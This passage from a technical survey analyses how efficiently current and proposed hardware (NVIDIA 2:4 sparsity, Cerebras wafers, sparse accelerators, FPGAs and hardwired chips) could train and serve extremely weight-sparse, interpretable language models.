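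Cetin and colleagues increased the penalty until fewer than one neuron fired on average, but the speedup never exceeded about 30%. A 30% speedup cuts running time by 23%, and the 18.8% speedup at their recommended setting cuts it by 16%, so that setting already saves about two-thirds of the time that these kernels can save. Making the neurons sparser would add little speed and lose some accuracy, which began to fall when fewer than 0.5% of neurons were active.

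Training is harder because the number of active neurons varies so much between tokens. The most active tokens often activated more than ten times as many neurons as the average token. Fragments of web addresses activated the fewest, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many, as did the first few tokens of any text. For training, Cetin and colleagues therefore store tokens with few active neurons in a compact table and the rest in dense form. The smallest model trained 1.5% slower than its dense counterpart, and the largest trained 21.9% faster. However, the largest also processed more text at once and used 22% more memory than its dense counterpart.

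In these models, inactive neurons also reduce the compute needed for the gradient, since the up and down weights of a neuron that didn't fire receive no gradient from that token. Activation sparsity might therefore shrink the dense gradient work that dominates training compute in weight-sparse models. But Gao and colleagues keep a quarter of activations nonzero, far above the roughly 1% density at which their sparse kernels begin to run faster than dense ones. On current GPUs, skipping those zeros one by one would probably be slower than multiplying them.

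### The densities that interpretability needs

The studies above contain few measurements near 0.1% density, the range required for interpretability. The existing results suggest that the best kernels for half-full matrices are the wrong starting point at this density.

Macko and Boža's kernel becomes slower than Sputnik, a 2020 kernel for general-purpose cores, when density falls to 5%. At 0.1% density, nonzero weights are about 1,000 positions apart on average, so around 62 extra zeros would have to be stored to bridge each gap. Each useful weight would then take about 1,260 bits, compared with 32 bits in a plain list of 16-bit weights and 16-bit positions. Kim and colleagues also tested their kernel on a public collection of sparse matrices from outside language modelling, most of them with over 95% zeros, and it was not consistently faster than Sputnik or NVIDIA's sparse library.

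A kernel can also keep using the tensor cores and skip any block that contains only zeros. Fan and colleagues tested SMaT, a kernel of this kind designed for scientific computing, and found that it ran faster than SpInfer only when more than 99.7% of the entries were zero. This is partly because few blocks are empty at higher densities. If the nonzero weights fall at random, only 8% of 16 by 16 blocks are empty at 1% density, compared with 46% at 0.3% and 77% at 0.1%. At OpenAI's density of 0.1%, skipping the empty blocks would leave 23% of the dense arithmetic, for a speedup of at most about 4.4. General-purpose cores would give a tenfold speedup if their hardware factor stayed at 100.

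Skipping inactive columns, as Kim and colleagues do, could in principle cut the reads in OpenAI's models by another factor of four. But each column in those models holds only about two nonzero weights, so checking whether to skip it could take as long as reading it.

The plausible range for h at 0.1% density is therefore very wide. With the extrapolated model factors, the serving penalty would be between 1 and 1.8 if single-token decoding kept the h of 3.6 measured at 5% density. The penalty would be between 28 and 50 if large batches had an h of 100. The low estimate relies on extrapolating to a density fifty times lower, and it applies to serving one user at a time. A commercial service shares each read of its weights among many users, so the higher estimate is probably more relevant to large products.

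Timing OpenAI's released models would not settle the question, because their matrices are too small. A dense 2,048 by 2,048 matrix takes up about 8 megabytes in half precision, which an H100 can read in under 3 microseconds. Fixed software delays can be much longer. Hu and colleagues cut the start-up delay of their 2:4 routine from 726 microseconds to 40, but even 40 microseconds would hide any gain from sparsity in a matrix this small. A better benchmark would use much wider matrices at 0.1% density and time them with one token, a few dozen tokens and several thousand.

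## Structured sparsity in mainstream accelerators

Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have had a mode that skips some zeros, as long as at most two of every four neighbouring values are nonzero. If this 2:4 mode suited interpretable models, researchers could run them on chips already in data centres.

### How 2:4 works

Suppose four neighbouring weights of one neuron are 0, 3, 0 and 5, and the matching inputs are a, b, c and d. Before the model runs, software packs the weights by keeping only 3 and 5, with a 2-bit position for each. The tensor core uses the positions to select b and d from the four inputs, then computes 3b + 5d. It performs two multiplications instead of four, so it can run at most twice as fast. With 16-bit weights, the group takes up 36 bits instead of 64. With 4-bit weights, it takes up 12 bits instead of 16, a smaller proportional saving because the positions still take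 up 4 bits.

*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* lists three restrictions. Only one of the two matrices in a multiplication can be sparse. The groups of four must lie along the dimension that the multiplication sums over, which for weights means each group belongs to a single neuron. And the speedup covers only the multiplication, so if the sparse matrix holds activations, the chip must also spend time compressing them for every new input.

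The second restriction causes trouble in training. *Compression Trinity* (2026) points out that the backward pass multiplies by the transpose of the weight matrix. The sum then runs across neurons, so the groups of four no longer line up with the order in which the hardware reads the matrix.

### Peak rates from Ampere to Rubin

The table gives NVIDIA's rated peak speeds in petaflops, or thousands of trillions of operations a second. The precision changes between rows, so only the last column can be compared across all generations.

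| Generation and chip | Precision | Dense peak | Sparse peak | Sparse ÷ dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (A100) | 16-bit | 0.31 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Hopper (H100) | 16-bit | 0.99 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 4-bit | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 4-bit | 15 | 20 | 1.33 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35 | 50 | 1.43 |

The advertised speedup from sparsity has shrunk. In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain that Blackwell Ultra raised the dense 4-bit rate by half and left the sparse rate unchanged. They attribute this to programmers having largely ignored 2:4 sparsity because forcing half the values to zero reduced accuracy too much.

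NVIDIA lists two peak rates for Rubin's 4-bit format, 50 petaflops for "inference" and 35 for "training". According to footnotes in NVIDIA's specification table, these are sparse and dense rates respectively, rather than measurements of different jobs. Sparsity therefore adds at most 43%. NVIDIA's *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* describes the 50 petaflops as a fivefold leap over Blackwell, which compares Rubin's sparse rate with Blackwell's dense one. Rubin's peak is 3.5 times Blackwell's for dense matrices and 2.5 times for sparse ones.

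The permitted pattern has changed too. *VR-SparseQuant* (Khaki, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ampere's 16-bit mode and Hopper's 8-bit mode can keep any two values in each group of four. Blackwell's 4-bit mode divides eight values into four adjacent pairs and keeps two whole pairs. Rubin's 4-bit mode again selects individual values. Blackwell and Rubin both keep half the values, but a matrix pruned for one may not fit the other.

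### What Rubin compresses

Earlier generations mainly offered 2:4 for weights, which developers could prune and compress in advance. Rubin's "adaptive sparsity" applies the pattern to activations while the model runs. NVIDIA's own description of the chip uses attention as its example:

1. The tensor cores multiply queries by keys as usual, producing a dense table of attention scores.
2. As the scores leave the tensor cores' local memory, the hardware compresses them into 2:4 form and records the positions of the values it kept.
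3. The softmax step, which turns scores into proportions, processes only the surviving scores.
4. The tensor cores multiply the result by the dense value matrix in sparse mode. The output is dense, so the rest of the model needs no changes.

Reports differ on whether this loses information. In February 2026, before NVIDIA had published the details, Chu and colleagues wrote that the hardware would remove only values that were already zero, without hurting accuracy. By July, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, described a fixed rule that keeps two values in every four and zeroes the rest. They doubted that a model could lose half its attention scores without becoming less accurate, and noted that NVIDIA had released no accuracy data. The later account fits NVIDIA's description better, since a fixed 2:4 format has no room for a third nonzero value.

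NVIDIA presented some accuracy results at the Hot Chips conference later in the year. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company's sparse benchmark scores tracked its dense ones. NVIDIA said sparsity could skip near-zero values throughout each transformer layer, including the MLPs. Operators have to switch the feature on, but NVIDIA said most models would need no retraining.

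*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* independently tested nearly the same attention operation, keeping the two largest of every four scores before the softmax, and compared it with storing attention values at lower precision. The sparse version was sometimes better at finding information in long texts, but never significantly better on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. This sparsity may therefore suit some tasks better than others, and a few matching benchmark scores can't establish that it is harmless.

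Khaki and colleagues found a different use for Rubin's sparse mode. They represent each block of activations as the sum of two 2:4 matrices, one coarse and one fine. If both matrices keep the same position, the second value corrects the rounding error of the first. The chip does as much arithmetic as it would for a dense 4-bit matrix, but the result is more accurate. On a 30-billion-weight model, perplexity fell from 6.85 with ordinary 4-bit rounding to 5.57, close to the 5.33 of the 16-bit original. The position bits make this accuracy possible, but each activation takes 6.5 bits instead of 4.5.

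### Measured speed and accuracy

*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* also timed 2:4 weights on three generations of GPU. Adding the pattern to 8-bit models made their linear layers, the ones that multiply by weight matrices, 1.65 times as fast on an L40S, 1.42 times on an H100 and 1.33 times on an RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card. These speedups correspond to hardware factors of 1.2 to 1.5. The scaling fits give a model factor of about 0.62 at 50% density, so a model trained from scratch with half its weights at zero might cost 0.75 to 0.94 times as much to serve as a dense model of equal loss. This estimate is optimistic because the fits allow nonzero weights to fall anywhere, and the 2:4 restriction would make each one somewhat less useful.

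Most developers have a better option than 2:4 sparsity, which is to use fewer bits per value. On the H100, 2:4 multiplication with 16-bit values ran at 0.74 times the speed of dense 8-bit multiplication and had between five and sixteen times the error. Each extra bit of precision halves the rounding error, but extra precision cannot restore the two of every four values that 2:4 discards. Sparsity became worthwhile only once the models already used the lowest precision that the chip supported. In 2026, two widely used open-source tools, the serving program vLLM and the compression library LLM Compressor, removed their 2:4 support because few people used it.

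Accuracy depends heavily on retraining. A Llama model with 8 billion weights, retrained with 2:4 sparsity on 13 billion tokens, processed prompts 27% faster than the dense 8-bit version and matched it on GSM8K. In shorter runs, perplexity recovered within 250 million tokens, but GSM8K scores stalled far below those of the fully retrained model. With Blackwell's paired pattern, the same amount of retraining did not restore usable reasoning. Loss can therefore recover well before task accuracy does, so comparing sparse and dense models on loss alone can be misleading.

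### Patterns that keep more weights

Several groups have responded by removing fewer weights. In *SlideSparse*, Shao, Hao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model at three levels of sparsity with otherwise identical settings. Its average score on reasoning tests was 54.0% when dense, 51.6% with at most six of every eight weights nonzero (6:8), and 15.3% with 2:4 sparsity.

No NVIDIA chip supports 6:8 directly, but Shao and colleagues found a way to run it on 2:4 hardware. They cover the eight positions with three overlapping windows, at positions 1 to 4, 3 to 6 and 5 to 8, and each window holds up to two nonzero weights. If the first window contains more than two, the surplus moves into the second, and any surplus there moves into the third. The three windows have room for six weights in total, so none are lost. The software also has to copy the inputs that appear in two windows,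 which it does while converting the inputs to lower precision.

The three windows contain 12 positions instead of 8, so the chip processes 1.5 times as much at up to twice the speed, for a gain of at most 2/1.5 = 1.33. Whole models came close to this limit when processing prompts on an A100, at 1.29 to 1.34 times the dense speed, and reached 1.18 to 1.19 on an RTX 4090. On Blackwell's B200, single 8-bit integer multiplications ran at over four times the dense speed. This gain was much larger because the dense program was slow, and Shao and colleagues say that NVIDIA had not yet fully optimised it.

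*SpenseGPT* (2026) instead keeps some rows and columns of each matrix dense and prunes the rest to 2:4. With a quarter of the MLP weights removed, the better of its two versions scored 70.76 on Qwen3-32B, compared with 71.68 for the dense model. At that sparsity, about half of each matrix is in 2:4 form. If that half ran twice as fast, the whole matrix would take three-quarters of the time, the same limit as for 6:8.

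Both methods make sparsity more practical for ordinary models by using denser matrices. A 6:8 matrix can be 750 times as dense as the matrices in OpenAI's sparsest models.

### Other makers' chips

Chu and colleagues report that AMD dropped structured sparsity for three low-precision formats on its Instinct MI355X accelerator to save chip area. Amazon went further than NVIDIA with Trainium2, which supports patterns as sparse as 1:4 and 4:16, where only a quarter of the weights are nonzero. Google's TPUs contain units called SparseCores, which speed up lookups in large embedding tables but don't skip zeros in ordinary weight matrices.

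Even Trainium2's sparsest patterns leave a matrix 250 times as dense as OpenAI's sparsest models.

### What 2:4 offers an interpretable model

At a density of 0.1%, a dense chip performs 1,000 multiplications for every useful one, and a chip in 2:4 mode performs 500. At best, 2:4 mode would therefore halve the extrapolated serving penalty, from 280–500 to 140–250. With the speedups measured on 8-bit models, the penalty would be about 165–385.

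Ordinary models lose accuracy when developers force them into the pattern, but OpenAI's models already fit it almost perfectly. A group of four weights breaks the pattern only if at least three are nonzero. If about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and these fall at random, the chance of that is about 4 × 0.001³, or one in 250 million. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about a million groups, so fewer than one matrix in 200 would contain a violation. The nonzero weights in a trained model are not placed at random and may cluster, but software could move or drop a few that break the pattern.

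The transposed matrix would almost always fit too, which would remove the obstacle that *Compression Trinity* describes. Once thinning had lowered the density, two of the three matrix products in each training step could run in 2:4 mode. If the third stayed dense, each step would take at least ⅔ × ½ + ⅓ = ⅔ of its former time.

Rubin's activation sparsity could help with that third product. Only a quarter of the activations in OpenAI's models are nonzero, and if they are randomly distributed, about 95% of groups have no more than two. Keeping the two largest in each group would discard about 5% of the nonzero activations, and training with this pattern might make up for the loss. However, only one matrix in a multiplication can be sparse, so when the chip multiplies weights by activations, researchers would have to choose which to compress and could not combine the savings from both.

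Neither Gao and colleagues nor Drori trained their models under an N:M pattern (at most N nonzero values in every M). *ELAS* (2026) trains language models with 2:4 activations, keeping the two largest values in every four, but it aims for more efficient training rather than interpretable neurons. The 2:4 rule alone would do little for interpretability, because a neuron with 2,048 inputs could still keep 1,024 of them, whereas neurons in OpenAI's sparsest models keep about two on average.

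A much sparser pattern, such as one nonzero weight in every 1,024, would give each neuron suitably few connections. But the hardware for 2:4 sparsity is simple because each multiplier selects from only four nearby inputs, using a 2-bit position. With one weight in 1,024, it would need to select from 1,024 inputs, using a 10-bit position. This would bring back the wiring problem of irregular sparsity, although the fixed number of weights per group would still divide the work evenly.

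### The widening gap between tensor cores and general-purpose cores

The other way to use a mainstream chip is to skip every zero on the general-purpose cores. On an H100, this beats dense multiplication only when fewer than about 1% of the entries are nonzero. The threshold is lower on newer chips because NVIDIA has increased tensor-core throughput more than general-purpose throughput.

NVIDIA lists Rubin at 4,000 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second on the tensor cores and 130 trillion 32-bit operations a second on the general-purpose cores. Chu and colleagues say the dense 16-bit rate is 1.6 times Blackwell's, which puts Blackwell at about 2,500 trillion. They also report that Blackwell has 160 groups of cores running at 1.90 GHz. If each group has 128 cores, as in Rubin, and each core performs two operations per cycle, Blackwell's general-purpose cores perform about 78 trillion operations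 a second in total.

The table shows the density at which the two kinds of core would take the same time. The fourth column assumes that both reach the same fraction of their peak speed. The last column starts from the 1% measured on the H100 and assumes that scattered data slows the general-purpose cores by a further factor of six on every chip.

| Chip and dense precision | Tensor cores (trillion operations/s) | Ratio to general-purpose cores | Break-even density from peak speeds | Break-even density scaled from the H100 |
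|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 16.5 | 6% | 1% |
| GB200, 16-bit | 2,500 | 32 | 3.1% | 0.5% |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4,000 | 31 | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17,500 | 135 | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 269 | 0.4% | 0.06% |

At equal precision, the ratio almost doubled between Hopper and Rubin, and the whole increase came with Blackwell. A sparse kernel would run about twice as fast on Rubin as on an H100, but dense 16-bit multiplication would run four times as fast. An interpretable model would therefore be cheaper to run on Rubin but further behind its dense competitor. The hardware factor would rise from 100 to about 187, and the serving penalty at 0.1% density would rise from 28–50 to 52–93.

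Lower precision widens the gap much more. NVIDIA doubled the width of Rubin's tensor cores only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Chu and colleagues think it did so because it expects most AI work to move to those formats. If an interpretable model tolerates 8-bit weights and activations, skipping its zeros on the general-purpose cores would take about 80% as long as multiplying every entry, zeros included, on the tensor cores. At 4 bits, multiplying every entry would be faster. The best choice on Rubin could then be to use the 2:4 mode, treating a matrix that is 99.9% zeros as if it were half full. At the rated speedup of 1.43, the serving penalty would be about 196 to 350.

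These estimates apply when arithmetic is the bottleneck. In single-token decoding, memory bandwidth matters more. NVIDIA's description of Rubin gives a peak of 22 terabytes a second, 2.8 times Blackwell's, although its specification table lists 19.2. General-purpose arithmetic grew only about 1.7 times, so the general-purpose cores can do roughly a third to two-fifths less arithmetic per byte they read. Unpacking compressed weights on those cores was already a bottleneck on the H100, so kernels that do it are likely to gain less from Rubin's faster memory than dense kernels do.

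Rubin HPC, a chip that NVIDIA announced in November 2026, may not reverse the trend, even though it has many more general-purpose cores. It has more than 50,000, compared with 28,672 in the current Rubin, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026). Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'*, says the chip will arrive in 2028 and infers that its package contains four dies, twice as many as the current Rubin. If those dies are similar to the current ones, the number of tensor cores would double as well and the ratio would not change. If the tensor cores instead stayed as they are, the 16-bit ratio would fall back to about 18, close to the H100's.

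Feynman, the architecture after Rubin, may matter more. Ibarra and colleagues report that it will have sparsity-aware instructions for moving data, which let programs skip unnecessary loads, stores and multiplications. How much these help at 0.1% density will depend on the smallest block they can skip. In a random matrix at this density, the share of blocks the chip would still have to process falls from 23% with 16 by 16 blocks to 1.6% with 4 by 4 blocks.

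## Chips built for irregular sparsity

If dense GPUs cause most of the penalty, a chip that skips zeros wherever they occur should have a hardware factor far below the 100 inferred for an H100. Researchers have designed many such chips, and a few companies sell them. The fairest tests compare a sparse design with a dense one on the same manufacturing process, so that neither benefits from smaller transistors.

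### Sparse and dense designs on the same process

*Sparse-on-Dense* (Yoon, Ryu and Kim, 2026) compared four published accelerators for irregular sparsity with a dense systolic array like the one in Google's TPU. It used chip-design software to estimate the area and energy of each in a 28-nanometre process.

ESE, which multiplies sparse weights by dense activations, is the sparse design closest to what a weight-sparse transformer needs. Each arithmetic unit holds a queue of incoming activations, compares their positions with that of its next nonzero weight, and multiplies the two when the positions match. Some units have more nonzero weights than others, so ESE also needs large buffers to keep them all busy.

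At 10% density, ESE did 1.8 times as much useful work per square millimetre of logic as the dense array. The dense array performs ten multiplications for each useful one at that density, so a useful multiplication in ESE needs 10/1.8 = 5.6 times as much area as one in a dense array running a dense model. The two designs do equal useful work per unit area at about 20% density, which implies a similar factor of 5.

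These figures leave out the main on-chip memory, which fills slightly more than half of the dense chip. If a sparse chip needed the same amount of memory for each useful multiplication, the factor for the whole chip would be about 3.1.

The scaling fits give a model factor of 0.36 to 0.45 at 10% density, so with h between 3.1 and 5.6, the serving penalty would be 1.1 to 2.5. If h stayed in that range at 0.1% density, the penalty would be 0.9 to 2.8, compared with 28 to 50 on an H100's general-purpose cores. The GPU would then account for more than nine-tenths of the penalty that remains after software skips the zeros.

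However, the density sweep stops at 10%, and ESE's method may not work as well far below that. At 10% density, the next activation with a nonzero weight is about ten positions away, but at 0.1% it is about a thousand away. *Griffin* (2021) classifies zero-skipping designs by how far a multiplier can reach for a nonzero number to replace a zero, and lists the buffers, selectors and adders this requires. Reaching a thousand positions away would need a different kind of circuit.

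ESE also used more energy at every density than Yoon and colleagues' own design, which stores weights in compressed form and expands them just before they enter a dense array. The expansion circuit adds only about 2% to the array's area, but the array still multiplies every zero, so at 0.1% density it would waste as much arithmetic as a GPU.

The other three sparse designs did worse than ESE. One was SIGMA. Judging by its routing network, it would have a hardware factor of only 1.3 if every unit stayed busy. In the version Yoon and colleagues tested, matching the nonzero weights with the nonzero activations took much longer than multiplying them. Their own design did 1.9 to 9.7 times as much work per unit of area at typical densities. But both matrices in that test were sparse, which makes the matching harder.

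The extra circuits matter less when memory takes up most of the chip. *The Sparsity Tax* (Westerink, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of a neuromorphic core, all designed for the same 22-nanometre process. A neuromorphic core is a processor that does work only when a neuron fires. In the simplest version, all the arithmetic units step through the weights together, including the zeros. The second version switches off any unit whose weight is zero, which saves some energy but no time, because the other units still have to finish. In the third, each unit has its own circuit for calculating addresses, so it can skip from one nonzero weight to the next.

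The three versions had nearly the same total area. The last was much faster at high sparsity, but its speedup was smaller than the reduction in work because it had to read the weights' positions, wait for the unit with the most weights to finish, and run steps that take equally long at any density. Its storage format would also be a problem for interpretable models. Like Macko and Boža's GPU format, it records the gaps between nonzero weights in 4 bits, which limits the speedup from skipping zeros to about 16 times. A longer gap field would raise that limit but use more bits per weight.

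### Cerebras: memory beside every core

Cerebras makes the best-known commercial processor that can skip individual zeros. Its current chip, the WSE-3, is a single 46,225-square-millimetre piece of silicon cut from a whole wafer. It has about 900,000 cores, each with 48 kilobytes of memory and a router connected to its four neighbours. Programs can set a core to start work when a packet of data arrives, so if the sender leaves out the zeros, no core processes them.

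The chip also has unusually high memory bandwidth for its arithmetic speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists a peak of 125 petaflops and 21 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth, so the chip needs about 6 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 300 for a data-centre GPU. The reuse of 32 estimated for large matrices at 0.1% density is well above 6, so most of the slowdown from memory traffic should disappear.

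But the hardware factor cannot be calculated from Cerebras's figures, because the 125 petaflops is a rate for sparse data and the company has not disclosed the dense equivalent.

Shah, Di and Becchi (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3*, provide an outside test of the computer built around this chip. Their program works as follows:

1. It spreads the dense matrix across a grid of cores, so that each row of cores holds certain rows of the matrix.
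2. A host computer sends in the sparse matrix as pairs of numbers, each giving a nonzero value and its column.
3. Routing cores along one edge pass each pair to the row of cores that holds the matching part of the dense matrix.
4. Those cores multiply and add, then pass their partial totals down the grid to be combined.

With 10% of the entries nonzero, the wafer ran up to 100 times as fast as a server CPU. Below 1%, the advantage shrank until the wafer was about as fast as the CPU, and sometimes slower, because the cores had too little work and sending data to and from the host took up a larger share of the time. At 0.01% density, the storage format also took 20 to 80 times as much space as a plain list of nonzero entries.

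This is a poor result at the densities that interpretability needs, but it may not apply to serving a language model. Shah and colleagues were interested in matrices too large for the wafer, so they sent the sparse matrix in from outside, whereas a language model's weights could stay on the wafer between tokens. If each nonzero weight took 16 bits plus 11.4 bits to record its position, and activations took up no space, the wafer's 44 gigabytes could hold almost 13 billion of them. That is more than a thousand times as many as in the largest sparse model in OpenAI's main comparison. The experiment had no GPU or dense baseline, so it can't show whether a sparse model on the wafer would be cheaper than a dense model elsewhere.

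Cerebras's research has a similar gap. *SPDF* (2023) and *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024) both compare measured with theoretical speedups for a single multiplication by a matrix of about 12,000 by 12,000. The *SPDF* plot comes from a 2021 talk. Both plots show how much of the skipped arithmetic becomes saved time on the wafer, but they don't compare the wafer with a GPU running a smaller dense model.

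OpenAI may soon be well placed to test this, because in January 2026 it announced an agreement worth over $10 billion for 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028. The capacity is mainly meant for fast responses from reasoning models.

### Moffett and Sparxity

Moffett AI, based in Shenzhen, sells cards that skip zeros when running trained models. According to 芯东西's *5个月近20亿，国内稀疏计算“领头羊”墨芯又融资了* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the company's latest funding, Moffett's S30 and S40 cards placed first in three consecutive rounds of MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark. The report gives no densities or dense baselines for these whole-system results, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from skipping zeros.

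A test with a Peking University research institute is more informative. On two models that analyse satellite and aerial images, Moffett's method increased throughput by a factor of up to 2.88 and reduced model size by a factor of up to 7.64, with almost no loss of accuracy. If both figures are for the same model and all the compression came from removing weights, the density was about 13% and the hardware factor about 2.7. Either assumption could be wrong. A density of 13% is also still 130 times that of OpenAI's sparsest models.

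*Moffett bets inference on sparsity with Antoum 2.0* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Moffett's planned second-generation chip will have 512 gigabytes of memory and target models with a trillion parameters. That memory could hold about 150 billion nonzero 16-bit weights with their positions, more than the 45 to 90 billion that a sparse equivalent of GPT-3 might need. Moffett has not disclosed prices or sales, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost of running a model on its cards.

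Sparxity, a German company formerly called SpiNNcloud, is designing a chip for dynamic sparsity, in which the active parts of a model change with each input. Evertiq's *Sparxity closes Series A, bringing total funding to $90 million* (2026) reports a target of "up to 44× faster AI inference in ultra-sparse models". This figure is a design goal rather than a measurement, and it applies to the new chip, not to the more than 70,000 chips the company has already produced.

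One of Sparxity's advisers worked on PEER, a design that divides a model into millions of very small experts and runs only a few at a time. Running such a model requires a chip to fetch small groups of weights from unpredictable places, but not to find single nonzero weights in a nearly empty matrix. A chip could therefore reach Sparxity's target and still be inefficient for weight-sparse transformers.

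### Wiring the weights into the circuit

If the weights never change, designers can avoid storing positions by building a separate circuit for each nonzero weight.

The easiest way to try this is with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and wiring users can reconfigure. In *Direct Spatial Implementation of Sparse Matrix Multipliers for Reservoir Computing*, Denton and Schmit (2021) built circuits for fixed matrices of 8-bit weights. The circuits receive each input one bit at a time. Each 1 in a weight's binary form requires a small adder, while each 0 requires at most a one-bit storage cell that passes the running total along. The amount of logic grew in proportion to the number of 1s, whether the 0s came from zero weights or from zero bits within nonzero weights.

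With 2% of the weights nonzero, the FPGA multiplied a matrix by a vector in under 120 nanoseconds, 50 to 86 times as fast as a V100 GPU running an optimised sparse kernel. The advantage shrank with larger batches, because the FPGA processes vectors one at a time while the GPU can process them together. The FPGA was also 4.1 to 47 times as fast as a simulated SIGMA, depending on the size and density of the matrix.

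If a weight takes the same amount of hardware in a sparse matrix as in a dense one, the hardware factor is close to 1, provided the dense model also runs as a fixed circuit on an FPGA. But a dense model can run on a GPU instead, and FPGAs need many extra transistors to be reconfigurable. Denton and Schmit calculate that one of the FPGA's logic cells uses about 512 transistors to do the work of a 16-transistor adder.

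FPGA capacity is the other limit. The largest matrix tested had about 420,000 nonzero weights. At that many per FPGA, the sparse models in OpenAI's main comparison, which have 0.9 to 7.4 million nonzero weights, would need roughly 3 to 18 FPGAs, plus hardware for attention and the dense table of token pairs. A laboratory that wants to study such a model at high speed could afford this.

Other FPGA designs compromise between fixed circuits and shared ones. *LogicSparse* (2025) gives separate circuits only to the layers that slow a network down. On LeNet-5, a small image classifier, it was faster than a dense version with a circuit for every weight and used about 5% as much logic. *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* (2021) packs several sparse sets of weights into one dense set, then sends each product to the right total. It needs less logic per weight than a fixed circuit, but it needs some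 of the routing that a fixed circuit avoids.

*Enhancing LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Inference through Architecture and Connectivity Optimization* (2026) deals with networks that replace each neuron's arithmetic with a table of precomputed outputs. The table doubles in size with every extra input bit, so each neuron can have only a few inputs. Neurons in OpenAI's sparsest models have about two nonzero inputs on average, so the sparsity that makes these models readable could also make them suitable for table-based hardware. However, nobody has shown that a language model works well in this form.

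### Models fixed in silicon

A custom chip avoids the FPGA's overhead. *HaShiFlex*, a design for image classifiers, is the clearest example of how this could help a sparse model. It rounds each weight to a power of two, so multiplying by a weight just shifts the input's bits, which requires only wiring. According to *HaShiFlex* (2025), removing a weight removes its wires and its adder, so area and energy fall in proportion to the number of weights removed, at any density. The final layer stays programmable, which allows limited retraining.

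The Toronto company Taalas has built all of Llama 3.1 8B, a dense language model with 8 billion weights, into the circuitry of its HC1 chip. The company's founder, Ljubisa Bajic, says in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it. Putting a different model on the chip requires changing two metal layers and takes about two months.

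Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that Taalas's HC1 chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times the previous best, with a tenth of the power. Taalas itself tested both the HC1 and NVIDIA's B200. The HC1 stores its weights in 3 and 6 bits, which makes its answers somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026).

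These gains come from not having to fetch weights, and they may not extend to skipping zeros. Taalas has kept the details secret, but if every weight position has its own transistor, a zero takes up as much room as any other value. At 0.1% density, a chip with 8 billion positions would then hold a model with only 8 million nonzero weights, about the size of the largest sparse model in OpenAI's main comparison.

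*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which the wiring stores the weights. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so each neuron has 16 regions, one for each value. Wires carry each input to the region that matches its weight. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total by that region's value, so a neuron with 2,880 inputs needs 16 multipliers instead of 2,880.

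In this scheme a zero weight needs no wire. But to save on manufacturing costs, all the chips share the same layout of neurons, and only the upper layers of wiring differ. Each neuron has counters for 3,392 inputs, of which a model at 0.1% density would use about three. A sparse model would save area only if designers replaced these neurons with much smaller ones, and even then the wires between them would need space.

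Liu and colleagues have not manufactured the chip, but they estimate from a detailed layout that 16 chips could run OpenAI's 120-billion-weight GPT-oss at 249,960 tokens a second, 5,555 times the speed of an H100 and 85 times that of a Cerebras wafer. Those ratios imply 45 tokens a second on the H100 and about 2,900 on the wafer, which look like speeds for a single user. The proposed system would reach its total by processing up to 216 texts at once, at about 1,160 tokens a second each. The estimated cost advantage is smaller. With new weights every year, the system would do 8.57 times as much work per dollar as H100s.

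Designing and preparing the first set of chips would cost about $184 million, and each change of weights would cost another $44 million. The cost of changing weights conflicts with one of the main reasons for making a model readable, which is to find and correct its mistakes. Taalas allows some changes through low-rank adapters, which add the product of two small matrices to a fixed weight matrix. These adapters are normally dense, so adding one to a sparse model could reconnect neurons that training had separated.

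### Training at 1 in 1,000

Fixed circuits could serve a model at 0.1% density but not train it, because training changes the weights at every step and each change would require a new circuit. Even an FPGA takes about 200 milliseconds to load a new circuit, after software computes the layout. Moffett's and Sparxity's chips are also for inference.

Of the hardware described here, only the Cerebras system can plausibly train such a model. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how it trains large dense models. An external memory unit sends the weights to the wafer one layer at a time, and the wafer sends back gradients, which the unit uses to update the weights. The optimiser's running averages for all the zero weights could therefore be stored in external memory instead of filling the wafer.

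The wafer can also avoid computing most of the dense gradient. Besides a program for ordinary sparse multiplication, Shah and colleagues wrote one that multiplies two dense matrices but calculates only chosen entries of the result. A sparse model needs this operation to compute gradients for its nonzero weights alone. With 10% of the entries chosen, the program ran up to 20 times as fast as a CPU, although the test used much narrower matrices than a training step would. The system would still need the full gradient occasionally.

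Software is another obstacle. Cerebras's standard PyTorch interface stores a sparse matrix in dense form with a separate record of which entries are zero, so researchers would have to write their own low-level programs to benefit fully from sparsity.

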